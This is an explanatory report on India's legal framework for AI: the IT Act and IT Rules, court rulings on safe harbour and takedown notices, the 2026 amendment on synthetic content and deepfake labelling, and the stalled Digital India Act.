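# How India regulates AI: the IT Rules, the proposed Digital India Act and the AI Governance Guidelines

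## What the government can do by rule and what needs an Act of Parliament

India has no Act of Parliament written specifically for artificial intelligence. Its binding provisions on AI-made content are in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (IT Rules), which apply to online platforms. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) added these provisions in February 2026. The IT Rules depend on the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), which covers electronic records, cybercrime and online platforms. In 2023 the government announced the Digital India Act to replace the IT Act, but it has published no draft bill. In November 2025 MeitY released the AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding framework that treated existing laws as enough for the time being. By June 2026 the government had begun to say that India needed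 a new law.

Much of the argument over these instruments is about what the government can do without Parliament. A ministry can change rules in weeks, but only within the limits of the IT Act. Parliament wrote the relevant parts of that Act in 2008, long before generative AI became a policy concern.

### Four instruments, in order of force

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | How fast it can change |
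|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Both Houses of Parliament, with the President's assent | Binds everyone within its terms; can create offences, fines and regulators | Slowly: the last broad revision of the IT Act took from 2006 to 2008 |
| Rules | The central government, under a power in an Act | Bind like law, but only within that power | In weeks or months: MeitY published its draft on AI content in October 2025 and brought the final version into force in February 2026 |
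| Advisory | A ministry, by letter to companies | No clear force of its own | In days: MeitY issued one on AI models on 1 March 2024 and replaced it on 15 March |
| Guidelines | A ministry, often with an expert committee | None; companies follow them voluntarily | Whenever the ministry chooses |

Rules of this kind are called delegated legislation. Parliament gives the executive the power to fill in details, and a court can strike down any rule that exceeds that power. Advisories carry more weight in practice than the table suggests, because the ministry that issues them also writes the rules and can argue in court that a company that ignored an advisory failed in its duties. A platform with a large Indian business may comply without testing whether it had to.

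### How the Act gives the rules their force

Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act defines an intermediary, "with respect to any particular electronic records", as anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits that record" or provides a service with respect to it. The section lists internet providers, search engines, web hosts, online marketplaces and cyber cafes as examples, and social media platforms fall within its general wording. Because the definition applies to particular records, the same company may be an intermediary for a video that a user uploads but not for a paragraph that its own chatbot writes.

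Section 79 gives intermediaries safe harbour, which is protection from liability for what their users post. Without it, a platform could face the same lawsuit or prosecution as the user. Business Standard's *Why India may rethink social media safe harbour over algorithmic influence* (2026) sets out the conditions for this protection. The intermediary must not initiate the transmission, select its recipient or modify the information. It must exercise due diligence and follow, in the section's words, "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe in this behalf". It loses the protection if it abets or induces the unlawful act, or if it "fails to expeditiously remove or disable access to that material" after gaining actual knowledge, or receiving a government notice, that someone is using the material unlawfully.

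The phrase about guidelines is the legal basis for the IT Rules. Section 87 lets the central government make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act", and its list of permitted subjects includes the guidelines that intermediaries must observe under section 79. The government must publish the rules in the official gazette. Section 87 does not require it to consult anyone first, although MeitY usually does.

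Parliament reviews rules after the government has made them. The government must lay each rule before both Houses for thirty days of session, but the rule is already in force during that time. If both Houses agree to amend or annul it, the rule changes or lapses from then on. A government that controls the lower house can usually block this, and the one serious attempt to use the procedure against platform rules failed. In March 2012 P. Rajeeve, an opposition member of the upper house, moved to annul the predecessor of today's IT Rules. According to the Mint article *SC Seeks Govt Reply on PIL Challenging Powers of IT Act*, Rajeeve argued that the rules went beyond the parent Act and amounted to private censorship because they pushed companies into judging what was lawful. The House rejected the motion that May. In practice, most of the scrutiny of rules comes from the courts.

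Under the present IT Rules, every intermediary must tell users what they may not post, take down unlawful material on a court order or government notice, and handle complaints. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India have further duties. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, the main ones are to appoint compliance staff, identify the first originator of a message in certain circumstances, and make a best effort to find some types of content by automated means. A duty to label AI-made content was added to these in 2026. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that does not observe the rules cannot rely on section 79.

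### Where a rule stops

A platform that loses safe harbour for breaking a rule loses a legal defence, but the loss carries no penalty of its own. Somebody still has to bring a case under another law, such as defamation, obscenity or copyright, and win it. In July 2021, for example, the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its protection because it had not appointed the officers that the new rules required. Twitter then appointed them, and in August the government told the court that the company now complied.

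MeitY cannot add a fine to the IT Rules, because rules made under an Act cannot create offences or penalties that the Act does not contain. Section 45 of the IT Act does set a general penalty for breaches that have none of their own, but a 2023 amendment capped it at 100,000 rupees (a little over $1,000), plus limited compensation to the person affected, which is trivial for a large platform. When Parliament wanted serious fines for misuse of personal data, it wrote them into a separate statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, which allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees.

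The other limit is that conditions on safe harbour affect only companies that need it. A bank that uses a model to score loan applications, or a hospital that uses one to read scans, is not hosting anything for third parties, so it has no section 79 protection to lose. The same is true of a developer that trains a model and licenses it to others. Whether a chatbot's operator counts as an intermediary for the chatbot's answers is open to argument, and if it does not, MeitY cannot make it one by amending the rules. The offences in the IT Act itself, such as publishing obscene material electronically, apply to anyone, whether or not they use AI, but only Parliament can add new ones.

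Several bodies think the government had already exceeded its rule-making power before it began regulating AI. PRS Legislative Research, which analyses bills and rules for members of Parliament, concluded that the 2021 rules may exceed the delegated power in places. The Bombay High Court stayed one part of the rules, a code of ethics for online news publishers and streaming services, because it appeared on first examination to be outside that power, according to Digital Planet (2023), a research programme at Tufts University. Sumant, Mishra and colleagues, at National Law University Jodhpur, have since examined whether the 2026 amendment falls within section 87.

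### The fact-check unit: a rule that went too far

The fullest ruling on the limits of the IT Rules came from a case the comedian Kunal Kamra brought in the Bombay High Court. In April 2023 MeitY had amended the rules to require platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep off their services anything about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such a post up would risk losing its safe harbour.

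The government's defence relied on the structure described above. It argued that the rule created no offence and that a platform was free to keep a flagged post and defend it in court. Two judges disagreed on this in January 2024. Justice Neela Gokhale accepted the defence, but Justice G.S. Patel reasoned that a commercial platform would never take that risk for a stranger's post, so a flag from the unit would work as a removal order regardless of the rule's wording. In March the government formally designated the unit, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day.

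A third judge, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, broke the tie on 20 September 2024 by siding with Patel. Article 19(2) of the Constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, and falsehood alone is not one of them. Chandurkar held that the government could not add it by rule. He also found that the words "fake or false or misleading" were too vague for a platform or a user to know what they covered, and that the arrangement made the government the judge of statements about itself. He held that the rule also went beyond the IT Act, and the court struck it down.

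Patel's point about incentives is useful for AI policy because MeitY can describe almost any duty as a mere condition of safe harbour. Under the reasoning in the Bombay judgment, the government can't defend a duty with that description alone, because the condition's effect on speech in practice also matters.

### The Sahyog portal: a notice that works like an order

A year later the Karnataka High Court took a much broader view of the government's powers in a dispute over Sahyog, a portal through which officials send takedown notices to platforms. SFLC.in, a digital-rights group in Delhi, traces the portal to a 2024 case in which the Delhi High Court saw a need for platforms to respond faster to such requests. The Ministry of Home Affairs launched Sahyog that year, and the ministry's cybercrime centre runs it for central ministries, state governments and local police.

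Officials can get content removed under two provisions of the IT Act. Section 69A expressly lets the government block content, but only on listed grounds such as national security and public order. The government must record its reasons in writing, and rules from 2009 add a committee and a hearing. Platform staff who disobey can be imprisoned for up to seven years. The government can also use the section to block a whole service, as it did with Telegram for six days in June 2026. The Delhi High Court upheld that block, and the lawyer Rahul Narayan, in *No Safe Harbour*, calls the ruling a risky precedent for every platform in India. Under section 79(3)(b), quoted earlier, a platform that ignores a government notice loses its protection. Sahyog notices use this section, which requires no committee or hearing and lists no grounds.

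X, formerly Twitter, went to court in March 2025. According to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025), it mainly argued that officials could not issue blocking orders under section 79 because section 69A and the 2009 rules already supply the procedure for blocking. X had some support in precedent. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the leading case on online speech, the Supreme Court of India (2015) upheld the earlier intermediary rules only after reading them narrowly, so that a platform had to act on a court order or a government notification but not on a private complaint. A later judgment in the CYRILLA database of digital-rights law repeats that court's description of section 79 as "an exemption provision". Such a provision sets out when a platform is protected from liability and, on X's reading, does not empower officials to issue orders.

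Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected all of this on 24 September 2025. According to The Quint's summary, the judge held that section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules together allow authorities to require platforms to remove unlawful content or lose safe harbour. The judge also held that *Shreya Singhal*, which dealt with the 2011 rules, did not settle the meaning of the 2021 rules, and that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke Article 19's free-speech guarantee, which belongs to citizens. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticises the 351-page judgment for "paying lip service to Article 19's limits".

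The two High Court rulings do not directly conflict, because the fact-check rule created a new class of forbidden speech, whereas a Sahyog notice is supposed to concern material that another law already forbids. But the courts differ on how much pressure the threat of losing safe harbour puts on platforms. If the Karnataka reading survives, a ministry can use notices to do much of what Parliament allowed through blocking orders, with far less procedure. The rules do not require anyone to tell users that their posts have been removed, though Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) describes a High Court decision that natural justice requires telling them.

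It may be some time before anyone knows whether it survives. X appealed the September 2025 judgment. In February 2026 Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani filed their own petitions in Bombay against the portal and against a 2025 amendment to Rule 3(1)(d), which they say permits takedowns "on wholly vague grounds", as The Wire reports. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted the hearing of X's appeal in Karnataka, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court stayed high court proceedings challenging validity of content takedown orders*. The judgment therefore stands for now.

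### Child abuse material: a sanction that fits badly

While that question is pending, the Supreme Court has identified a further use for the Sahyog portal. In *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), an order of 15 October on child sexual abuse material online, Justices J.B. Pardiwala and K. Vinod Chandran directed the creation of a national database of known files and web addresses, as Yadav reports in *Children too have fundamental right to access internet*. They also saw Sahyog as a means of detecting and removing the material. They added that they expected much more of the portal than it can do at present, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026).

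The case began when a man was prosecuted for having child sexual abuse material on his phone, and the Madras High Court quashed the prosecution. The main question on appeal was whether possessing or viewing such material is an offence. But in its 2024 judgment the Supreme Court also held that a platform must obey the child-protection statute to claim section 79 protection, which meant reporting abuse material to the police as well as deleting it. The court thus added to the conditions for protection, roughly as MeitY does by rule. By August 2026 it was recording serious lapses by platforms in following those directions.

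The October order has a part on penalties for persistent failure to comply with the IT Rules, under headings that refer to a need to "rethink and move beyond Section 79" and to "exemplary monetary fines". The bench reportedly considers loss of safe harbour too drastic for routine lapses and too weak against persistent ones. The way Section 79 works supports this view. Rule 7 does not limit the loss to the post at issue, so one late removal could in principle expose a platform to claims over much else that it hosts, and a court will hesitate to go that far. But a platform that fails every week may face no consequences, because victims of this kind of abuse seldom sue and a prosecutor still has to prove an offence.

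A graded scale of fines would fit better, but MeitY has no power to introduce one by amending the IT Rules. It also has no power to rewrite section 79. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* notes that MeitY's early-stage plan to withdraw safe harbour from platforms that rank content by algorithm would need Parliament's approval.

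## Regulating AI by amending the IT Rules

MeitY first tried to deal with AI by writing to platforms about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people or events. In November 2023, after a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread online, the ministry reminded large platforms that the IT Rules already required them to remove such material promptly. An advisory that December told platforms to explain to users, in clear language, what the rules forbade them to post. Both letters applied existing rules and created no new duties.

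The advisory of 1 March 2024 went much further, telling companies to get the government's permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India, and to warn users that the output might be wrong. The IT Act gives the ministry no power to license AI models. After sharp criticism from industry, the junior IT minister said that start-ups did not need permission, and on 15 March MeitY issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India, reports that an official suggested the idea had come from another agency, not MeitY.

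According to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in India*, the 2026 amendment made parts of these advisories binding, namely those on labels, unique identifiers and automated tools.

### From the October draft to the final text

MeitY published a draft amendment on 22 October 2025 and asked for comments by 6 November, as Storyboard18's *MeitY releases draft IT Rules; targets deepfakes, synthetic content* (2025) reported. The draft covered any information that a computer had created or altered so that it reasonably appeared authentic, which could have included text. Labels on this content had to fill at least 10% of the visual area, or the first 10% of an audio clip, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

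The ministry issued the final text on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force ten days later. It narrowed the definition to audio and visual content, excluded ordinary editing and office work, and replaced the 10% label with a requirement that labels be prominent. According to a later note on Mondaq, comments on the draft led to the narrower definition. But the ministry also shortened the deadlines for removing content, which the October draft had not changed, so people who commented in the autumn had no chance to address what became the most disputed part of the amendment.

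### What the amendment requires

Under MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), content must meet two tests to count as synthetically generated information. First, a computer must have created or altered it so that it appears real, authentic or true. Second, it must depict a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". An obvious cartoon of a politician fails the first test, and a realistic picture of an imaginary chair probably fails the second.

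The definition has three exclusions:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning;
- good-faith preparation of documents, slides, training material or research, including hypothetical examples, unless the result is a false document or record;
- use of software solely to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

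The definition does not mention AI, so it also covers convincing fakes made by hand in ordinary editing software. It does not cover text written by AI, as the law firm Freshfields points out. But in August 2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, included synthetic text among the deepfake threats the government was addressing, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

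Rule 3(3) contains one of the two main sets of duties. It applies to any intermediary whose service can be used to make or share synthetic content. The intermediary must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users making or sharing synthetic content that breaks any law. The rule names four kinds: sexual abuse material and other obscene or intimate content; false documents; material on obtaining or making explosives and arms; and depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. All other synthetic content must carry a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start if it is audio. Where technically feasible, it must also carry permanent metadata with an identifier that traces the content to the intermediary's system. The intermediary may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

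Rule 4(1A) applies only to social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Before publishing a post, the platform must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if either shows that it is. A platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content in breach of the rules is deemed to have failed to exercise due diligence.

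The new deadlines apply to all content, whether or not AI had any part in it.

| What starts the clock | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint by or for the person shown, about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Most other requests to remove content that the rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |
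| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

Platforms that break these rules face the usual penalty of losing safe harbour. Under the amendment, removing content in line with the rules, including with automated tools, does not breach the conditions of section 79. A platform therefore risks its legal protection if it leaves unlawful content up too long, but not if it mistakenly removes lawful content while trying to comply.

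### A deepfake from prompt to takedown

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a realistic video in which a named lecturer confesses to selling exam papers. The student posts it on a platform with more than five million Indian users, and the lecturer finds it that evening.

The video meets the definition and is likely to deceive, so the chatbot's operator would have to try to block it, not just label it. But this duty applies only if the operator is an intermediary. On 29 July 2026 Prasada told the lower house of Parliament that whether an operator is an intermediary "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed", among other things, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). Prasada was also asked whether the government would issue guidelines to distinguish AI systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own, but did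 not promise any guidelines in reply.

It is unclear whether the operator is an intermediary. Rule 3(3) covers intermediaries that offer tools for creating content, which suggests that at least some companies offering such tools can be intermediaries. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, reads the amendment as requiring intermediaries that provide these tools to label their output. But the student supplied only a prompt and the operator's own system composed the video, so it is hard to argue that the operator received or transmitted it on someone else's behalf, as the Act's definition requires. Even if the operator qualifies, it may have little protection to lose, because section 79 protects only companies that do not modify the information they carry, and a company that generates a video may not meet that condition. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary'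 status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported in September that the government had a similar doubt about whether Meta is an intermediary for the ads it shows.

If the chatbot's operator licensed the model from another company, the IT Rules give that company no duties, because it received nothing from the student and hosted nothing for anyone. The metadata need not identify that company either, since the identifier has to point to the intermediary's system, not to the model inside it. A company that both trains and runs a model can have duties only as the operator. If the student had run a downloaded model on a laptop, no intermediary would have been involved in making the video, and the video would probably carry no label or metadata.

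When the student uploads the video, the platform must ask whether it is synthetic. The student says no, but the platform must still check, which may be easy if the chatbot's metadata is intact and hard if the student re-recorded the video from a screen. If the platform finds that the video is synthetic, a label is probably not enough, because Rule 3(3) also covers services for sharing synthetic content and requires reasonable measures against deceptive videos. If the platform takes reasonable measures and still misses it, it has probably not broken the rules. Rule 4(1A) would not have required a smaller platform to ask or check.

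Once the lecturer complains of impersonation, the platform has two hours to take reasonable steps to remove the video. If it instead receives a court order or a notice from an authorised official, it has three hours. If a colleague complains independently, the 36-hour limit applies. The platform may also suspend the student's account, but it must preserve the evidence. According to MeitY's FAQs, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, the platform may also have to disclose the student's identity to the complainant or the authorities where the law requires it.

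The student may face prosecution. If the platform missed its deadline, the lecturer could sue it and argue that section 79 no longer protects it, but would still have to prove the underlying claim. The IT Rules give the lecturer no claim against the model's developer.

### Continuous labels and binding advisories

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the amendment took effect, MeitY proposed another. The draft would add Rule 3(4), which would make safe harbour conditional on compliance with the ministry's advisories, clarifications, codes of practice and similar documents. According to ThePrint (2026), the ministry said it wanted to strengthen compliance with these documents. If the rule had existed in March 2024, a platform that ignored the letter on AI permissions would have had to weigh the risk of losing safe harbour against the cost of a court challenge.

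The draft would require directions to be in writing and consistent with the IT Act and IT Rules. The law firm JSA (2026) advises that a company could use Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets High Courts review government action, to challenge a direction that overreaches. It also tells clients to set up a formal process for receiving and reviewing MeitY's letters, because what is now "reputational pressure" would become an express legal duty. Other parts of the package concern news. The Tribune reports that the package would extend compliance requirements to users' posts on news and current affairs, and ThePrint reports that the ministry could refer content to its oversight committee without waiting for a complaint.

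In April MeitY added a proposal to replace the "prominent visibility" requirement for labels with a "continuous and clearly visible display" for as long as the content plays, according to the draft wording in Deccan Chronicle (2026). A notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough, as ThePrint explains. The ministry extended the deadline for comments on the whole package to 7 May. In its consultation notice (2026), it had promised not to disclose submissions to anyone "at any stage", which may encourage frank comments but also prevents outsiders from comparing them with the final text.

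Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. In July the press still described continuous labels as a proposal. On 22 August an official said MeitY might bring in the rule on advisories separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

Meanwhile, the ministry has kept issuing advisories. During protests in October, it urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). In a letter on 2 December, it asked them to share takedown notices with the affected users, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports. This would protect users, but for now a platform that ignores the request breaks no express rule, and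 a user who isn't notified cannot rely on the letter alone.

### Is this a good way to regulate AI?

The government's main defence is that the rules were enough for the problems AI had caused so far. S. Krishnan, the most senior official at MeitY, made this case in July 2026 but also said the time had probably come to consider separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Amending the rules took India from a draft on deepfakes to binding duties in four months, and a bill would almost certainly have taken longer.

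Others have supported a narrow approach without endorsing every use of the IT Rules. Mohanty and Sahu advised the government in 2024 to address specific issues such as deepfakes instead of regulating the underlying technology. None of the industry representatives they interviewed wanted a standalone AI law, and one academic told them that India needed "more guidelines, less hard-coded legislation". The case for this approach is strongest for deepfakes that humiliate or impersonate someone, since the harm is well understood and a victim needs the material removed within hours.

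Amending the rules quickly has also caused problems. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, six days after the amendment took effect, fixed references to the wrong criminal statute. Because the rules are easy to revise, the ministry could drop the 10% label before the rule became final, but a platform that designed its labels for the February text learned in April that it might have to redesign them. Digital rights groups have raised concerns about the "flurry" of amendments, according to DT Next's *Always-on, unmissable labels*.

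In May 2026 the Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, proposed labelling AI content in ads according to the risk it poses, as Rediff's *AscI Proposes Guidelines For Labelling AI-Generated Ad Content* (2026) reports. The IT Rules, by contrast, require a label on all lawful synthetic content within their definition, whether or not it is likely to mislead anyone.

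Critics' main legal objection is to the proposal on advisories. The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) at National Law University Delhi argues that the proposal exceeds the power Parliament delegated in section 87, and that it avoids parliamentary scrutiny because the government need not lay advisories before Parliament. The government can give two answers, but both are weak. The first is that Parliament would still see Rule 3(4) itself, but the rule would show it only a general duty to obey, not the instructions that platforms would later have to follow. The second is that the draft requires every direction to be consistent with the Act, but companies would have to pay to test each instruction in court and may prefer to comply.

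The same objection is weaker against the February amendment, which MeitY issued as a rule after publishing a draft. Parliament still did not debate it, and the requirement to build filters into content-making tools goes well beyond the older duties to warn users and remove posts. A court could reasonably ask whether this requirement is a guideline for intermediaries or a new kind of product regulation.

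The objection that affects most people is that platforms will remove too much. A platform with three hours to respond has little time to get legal advice on a doubtful post. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises the three-hour limit along with the proposal on advisories. It quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, as warning that the Sahyog portal would become "the primary censorship tool", partly because the portal is simple and fast. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, describes officials using section 79 notices to get posts removed with little transparency or legal recourse.

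Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India from January to June, up from 28,000 in the same months a year earlier, according to Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why*. The figure includes more than AI content, and it does not show how many restrictions were mistaken or how many the new deadline caused. But with so many more restrictions, the same error rate now affects far more people. If one in a hundred of these restrictions was a mistake, about 54,000 items were wrongly restricted.

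The government points to safeguards. According to Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021*, an October 2025 amendment was meant to make takedown notices more transparent and accountable. Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026) reports a senior MeitY official's statement that the ministry does not issue takedown orders. But other ministries and the police send notices too, and MeitY writes the deadlines that give those notices their force. The two-hour limit for intimate images and impersonation is easier to defend, because the person harmed makes the complaint. The three-hour limit also covers political speech that an official considers unlawful, and the case for such a short deadline is much weaker there.

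Some AI harms never pass through a platform. Mohanty and Sahu list thirteen kinds of AI risk, including discrimination in hiring, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The February amendment deals mainly with the first, harmful content such as deepfakes. One activist told them that the government's own use of AI needed "immediate intervention" and called for a review of facial recognition in public services. The usual reply is that other laws and regulators fill the gap. CMS lists several, including the data protection and consumer statutes and the central bank's framework for responsible AI in finance, though some are binding and others are only guidance. The IT Rules offer no remedy to a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects unfairly, so the applicant would have to find one among these other measures.

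## The Digital India Act: what was proposed and why no bill followed

MeitY had identified many of these gaps by March 2023, almost three years before it added duties on AI content to the IT Rules. Inc42's *Digital India Act* reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, presented the ministry's plan for a Digital India Act in Bengaluru on 9 March, and that MeitY released the slides the next day. The slides, MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), are still the best evidence of what the Act would have contained. Many are in note form, so they give a fair idea of what the ministry wanted to change but much less detail about how it would do so.

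### The case against the IT Act

MeitY's main complaint was that the IT Act was out of date. Parliament had passed it to give legal recognition to electronic records, transactions and signatures. By the ministry's count, the number of Indians online had grown from 5.5 million at that time to 850 million in 2023. By then, the ministry was using "intermediary" for businesses as different as online shops, streaming services and AI companies.

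In an annex, MeitY listed seven limitations of the Act. It said the Act had no full set of user rights, no separate approaches to harmful and to illegal content, and too little on assessing "high risk automated-decision making systems". The list also included the lack of a unified regulator, a dedicated investigating body and a quick way to settle disputes.

Chandrasekhar sometimes overstated the case. In December 2023 he said that the Act did not even contain the word "internet", according to Rediff's *Digital India Act won't be in place before 2024 election* (2023). But its definition of an intermediary has included internet service providers since the 2008 amendment. The better argument was that the definition groups very different businesses together.

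The ministry planned the new Act as one of four measures, alongside a data protection statute, a national data governance policy and changes to the penal code to cover cybercrime.

### What only an Act could have changed

MeitY wanted separate rules for each class of intermediary, including search engines, gaming, advertising technology, telecom companies and AI. It could do part of this without Parliament, since the IT Rules already give large social media platforms extra duties. But it cannot use the rules to change who counts as an intermediary. A new statutory definition that named AI services could have settled whether a chatbot's operator is an intermediary, a question the government was still answering with "it depends" in July 2026. In *The Digital India Act* (2023), the law firm Khaitan & Co also expected the proposed law to impose duties on online businesses that are not intermediaries,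 which no amendment to the IT Rules could do.

On one slide MeitY asked, "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" Chandrasekhar seems to have thought there should not. In a remark to Business Standard quoted by The Leaflet, he proposed abolishing the section 79 protection completely and making platforms responsible for checking for misinformation, toxic content and illegal content. Khaitan & Co predicted a milder change, in which each class of intermediary would keep its protection as long as it met duties written for that class.

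Only Parliament could do either of these things. If it had abolished safe harbour, the government could no longer have enforced its rules by threatening to withdraw that protection, and would have needed another method, most likely direct duties backed by fines. MeitY did propose "deterrent, effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties", which it cannot create by rule, but it gave no amounts.

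It also saw an urgent need for a specialised body to deal with civil and criminal offences committed online. The closest it had come through rules was an October 2022 amendment that created three Grievance Appellate Committees to hear users' complaints about platforms' content decisions. According to The Hindu, users had filed seventeen appeals since the committees' website opened on 1 March 2023. The committees can tell a platform to restore or remove a post, but they cannot try offences or award damages, powers that would require a statute. A body with those powers might have given the lecturer in the deepfake example a faster route to compensation than an ordinary lawsuit.

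The passage on AI was a single bullet point, in which MeitY proposed the "definition and regulation of hi-risk AI systems" through a legal and institutional framework for testing quality. The framework would cover, among other things, algorithmic accountability, security weaknesses, and the use of AI to target advertising and moderate content. Elsewhere in the slides, the ministry proposed periodic risk assessments by digital companies, and rights for users against discrimination and automated decisions. Provisions like these could have applied to loan-scoring and hiring software, which falls outside the IT Rules. A statutory testing regime might also have given MeitY a legal basis for the permission requirement it tried to impose by letter a year later.

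It is impossible to tell how strict the regime would have been. MeitY did not define "high-risk". Its annex suggests that it meant automated decisions, but The Leaflet, reporting on the consultations, gave systems that create deepfakes as the example. The ministry also did not say whether companies would have to pass a test before releasing a system. It was more definite about spy-camera glasses and wanted strict regulation before they reached the market, identity checks on buyers and criminal penalties.

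### Two positions on AI in one spring

Less than a month after the Bengaluru event, the government gave Parliament an answer that seemed inconsistent with it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, told the lower house in writing on 5 April 2023 that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", Deccan Herald reported. A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, the head of the software company Zoho, had called for immediate steps to regulate AI, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. Then on 23 May, Chandrasekhar told a second consultation, in Mumbai, that the new framework would have a chapter on emerging technologies, particularly AI.

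In the sentence that the press quoted, Vaishnaw did not distinguish between a statute devoted to AI and an AI chapter in a general law, though his answer could be read as ruling out only the first. Mohanty and Sahu attribute the government's changes of position to differing views within it, and describe MeitY as favouring a lighter touch than some other officials wanted. That explains this episode less convincingly, because both ministers worked at MeitY.

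### The drafts that did not appear

The government had discussed revising the IT Act before the Bengaluru slides. In June 2021 Ajay Prakash Sawhney, then MeitY's most senior official, said that the Act needed updating but that the data protection bill came first, according to DT Next (2021). In April 2022 Chandrasekhar announced that work on a Digital India Act would begin "very shortly", The Quint reported.

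The government then repeatedly missed the expected dates for a draft. In November 2022 Chandrasekhar said that a draft framework was expected by early 2023, according to a report reposted as WebJosh's *Significant work done, draft Digital India Act framework by early 2023*. In January 2023 Lele wrote in *Digital India Act to be more principle-based* that the government was "close to drafting" the law. In March Sulata Deo, a member of the upper house, asked what had happened to a bill that she said had been due the previous winter. MeitY's reply, *Digital India Bill* (2023), confirmed that the government had neither published a draft nor given notice of a bill. In Bengaluru, Chandrasekhar had refused to give a date, saying that if consultation took another five months, "so be it". After the Mumbai meeting The Leaflet expected a draft in the first week of June 2023, but none came out.

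In December 2023 Chandrasekhar said, "We have the draft ready", but added that there was too little time to consult on it and pass it before the 2024 general election. He lost his own race in that election, and Jitin Prasada became junior IT minister in June 2024. Vaishnaw stayed on as cabinet minister.

Official bodies continued to treat the Act as an active project. BW Marketing World's *No New Draft For Broadcasting Bill, MIB Confirms* reported that the broadcasting ministry had decided in late 2024 against a new draft of its own bill, which would have covered online content creators, and that the government would deal with any remaining issues in the Digital India Act.

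The government's draft report on AI governance, published for comment in January 2025, also treated the Act as still to come. The subcommittee that wrote it recommended forming a group to suggest measures for "the proposed legislation like Digital India Act", as Storyboard18 reported. These measures were meant to harmonise the legal framework, build up regulators' technical capacity and improve how the government settles digital disputes. Creative First, a site for the creative industries, welcomed the recommendation but noted that nothing significant had happened on the Act since the two consultations of 2023. Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, also recorded that no draft had circulated.

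After MeitY proposed its rules on synthetic content, a parliamentary committee on AI noted that the Act was still "under formulation", according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. In December 2025, Singh (2025) described the Act as stalled in a report for the news site MediaNama, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*.

In 2026 ministers began to discuss the IT Act's shortcomings again, this time mainly because of AI. Vaishnaw said in June that the Act might not be adequate for the technology (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), a column for privacy professionals, speculated that an AI law might become part of the long-awaited revision of the IT Act. Meanwhile the Ministry of Home Affairs proposed a much smaller amendment to the existing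 Act, under which only police officers above the rank of inspector could investigate cybercrime (Hindustan Times, *IT Act amendment proposed*, 2026). The ministry would have had less reason to propose this if it expected the Act to be replaced soon.

### Why the Act stalled

Chandrasekhar gave the clearest official explanation in December 2023, when he said that the prime minister insisted on extensive consultation for every digital law and that the election was too close. This explains why the government did not pass a bill before the election, but not why it did not publish one. Under the plan in the Bengaluru slides, the ministry would write a draft and then consult the public on it, so it needed only a finished draft to start the consultation. The explanation also does not cover the period after the election, which was over by June 2024.

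Sawhney said that data protection came first, which explains some of the earlier delay. Parliament passed the data protection law in August 2023, after years of work and several drafts.

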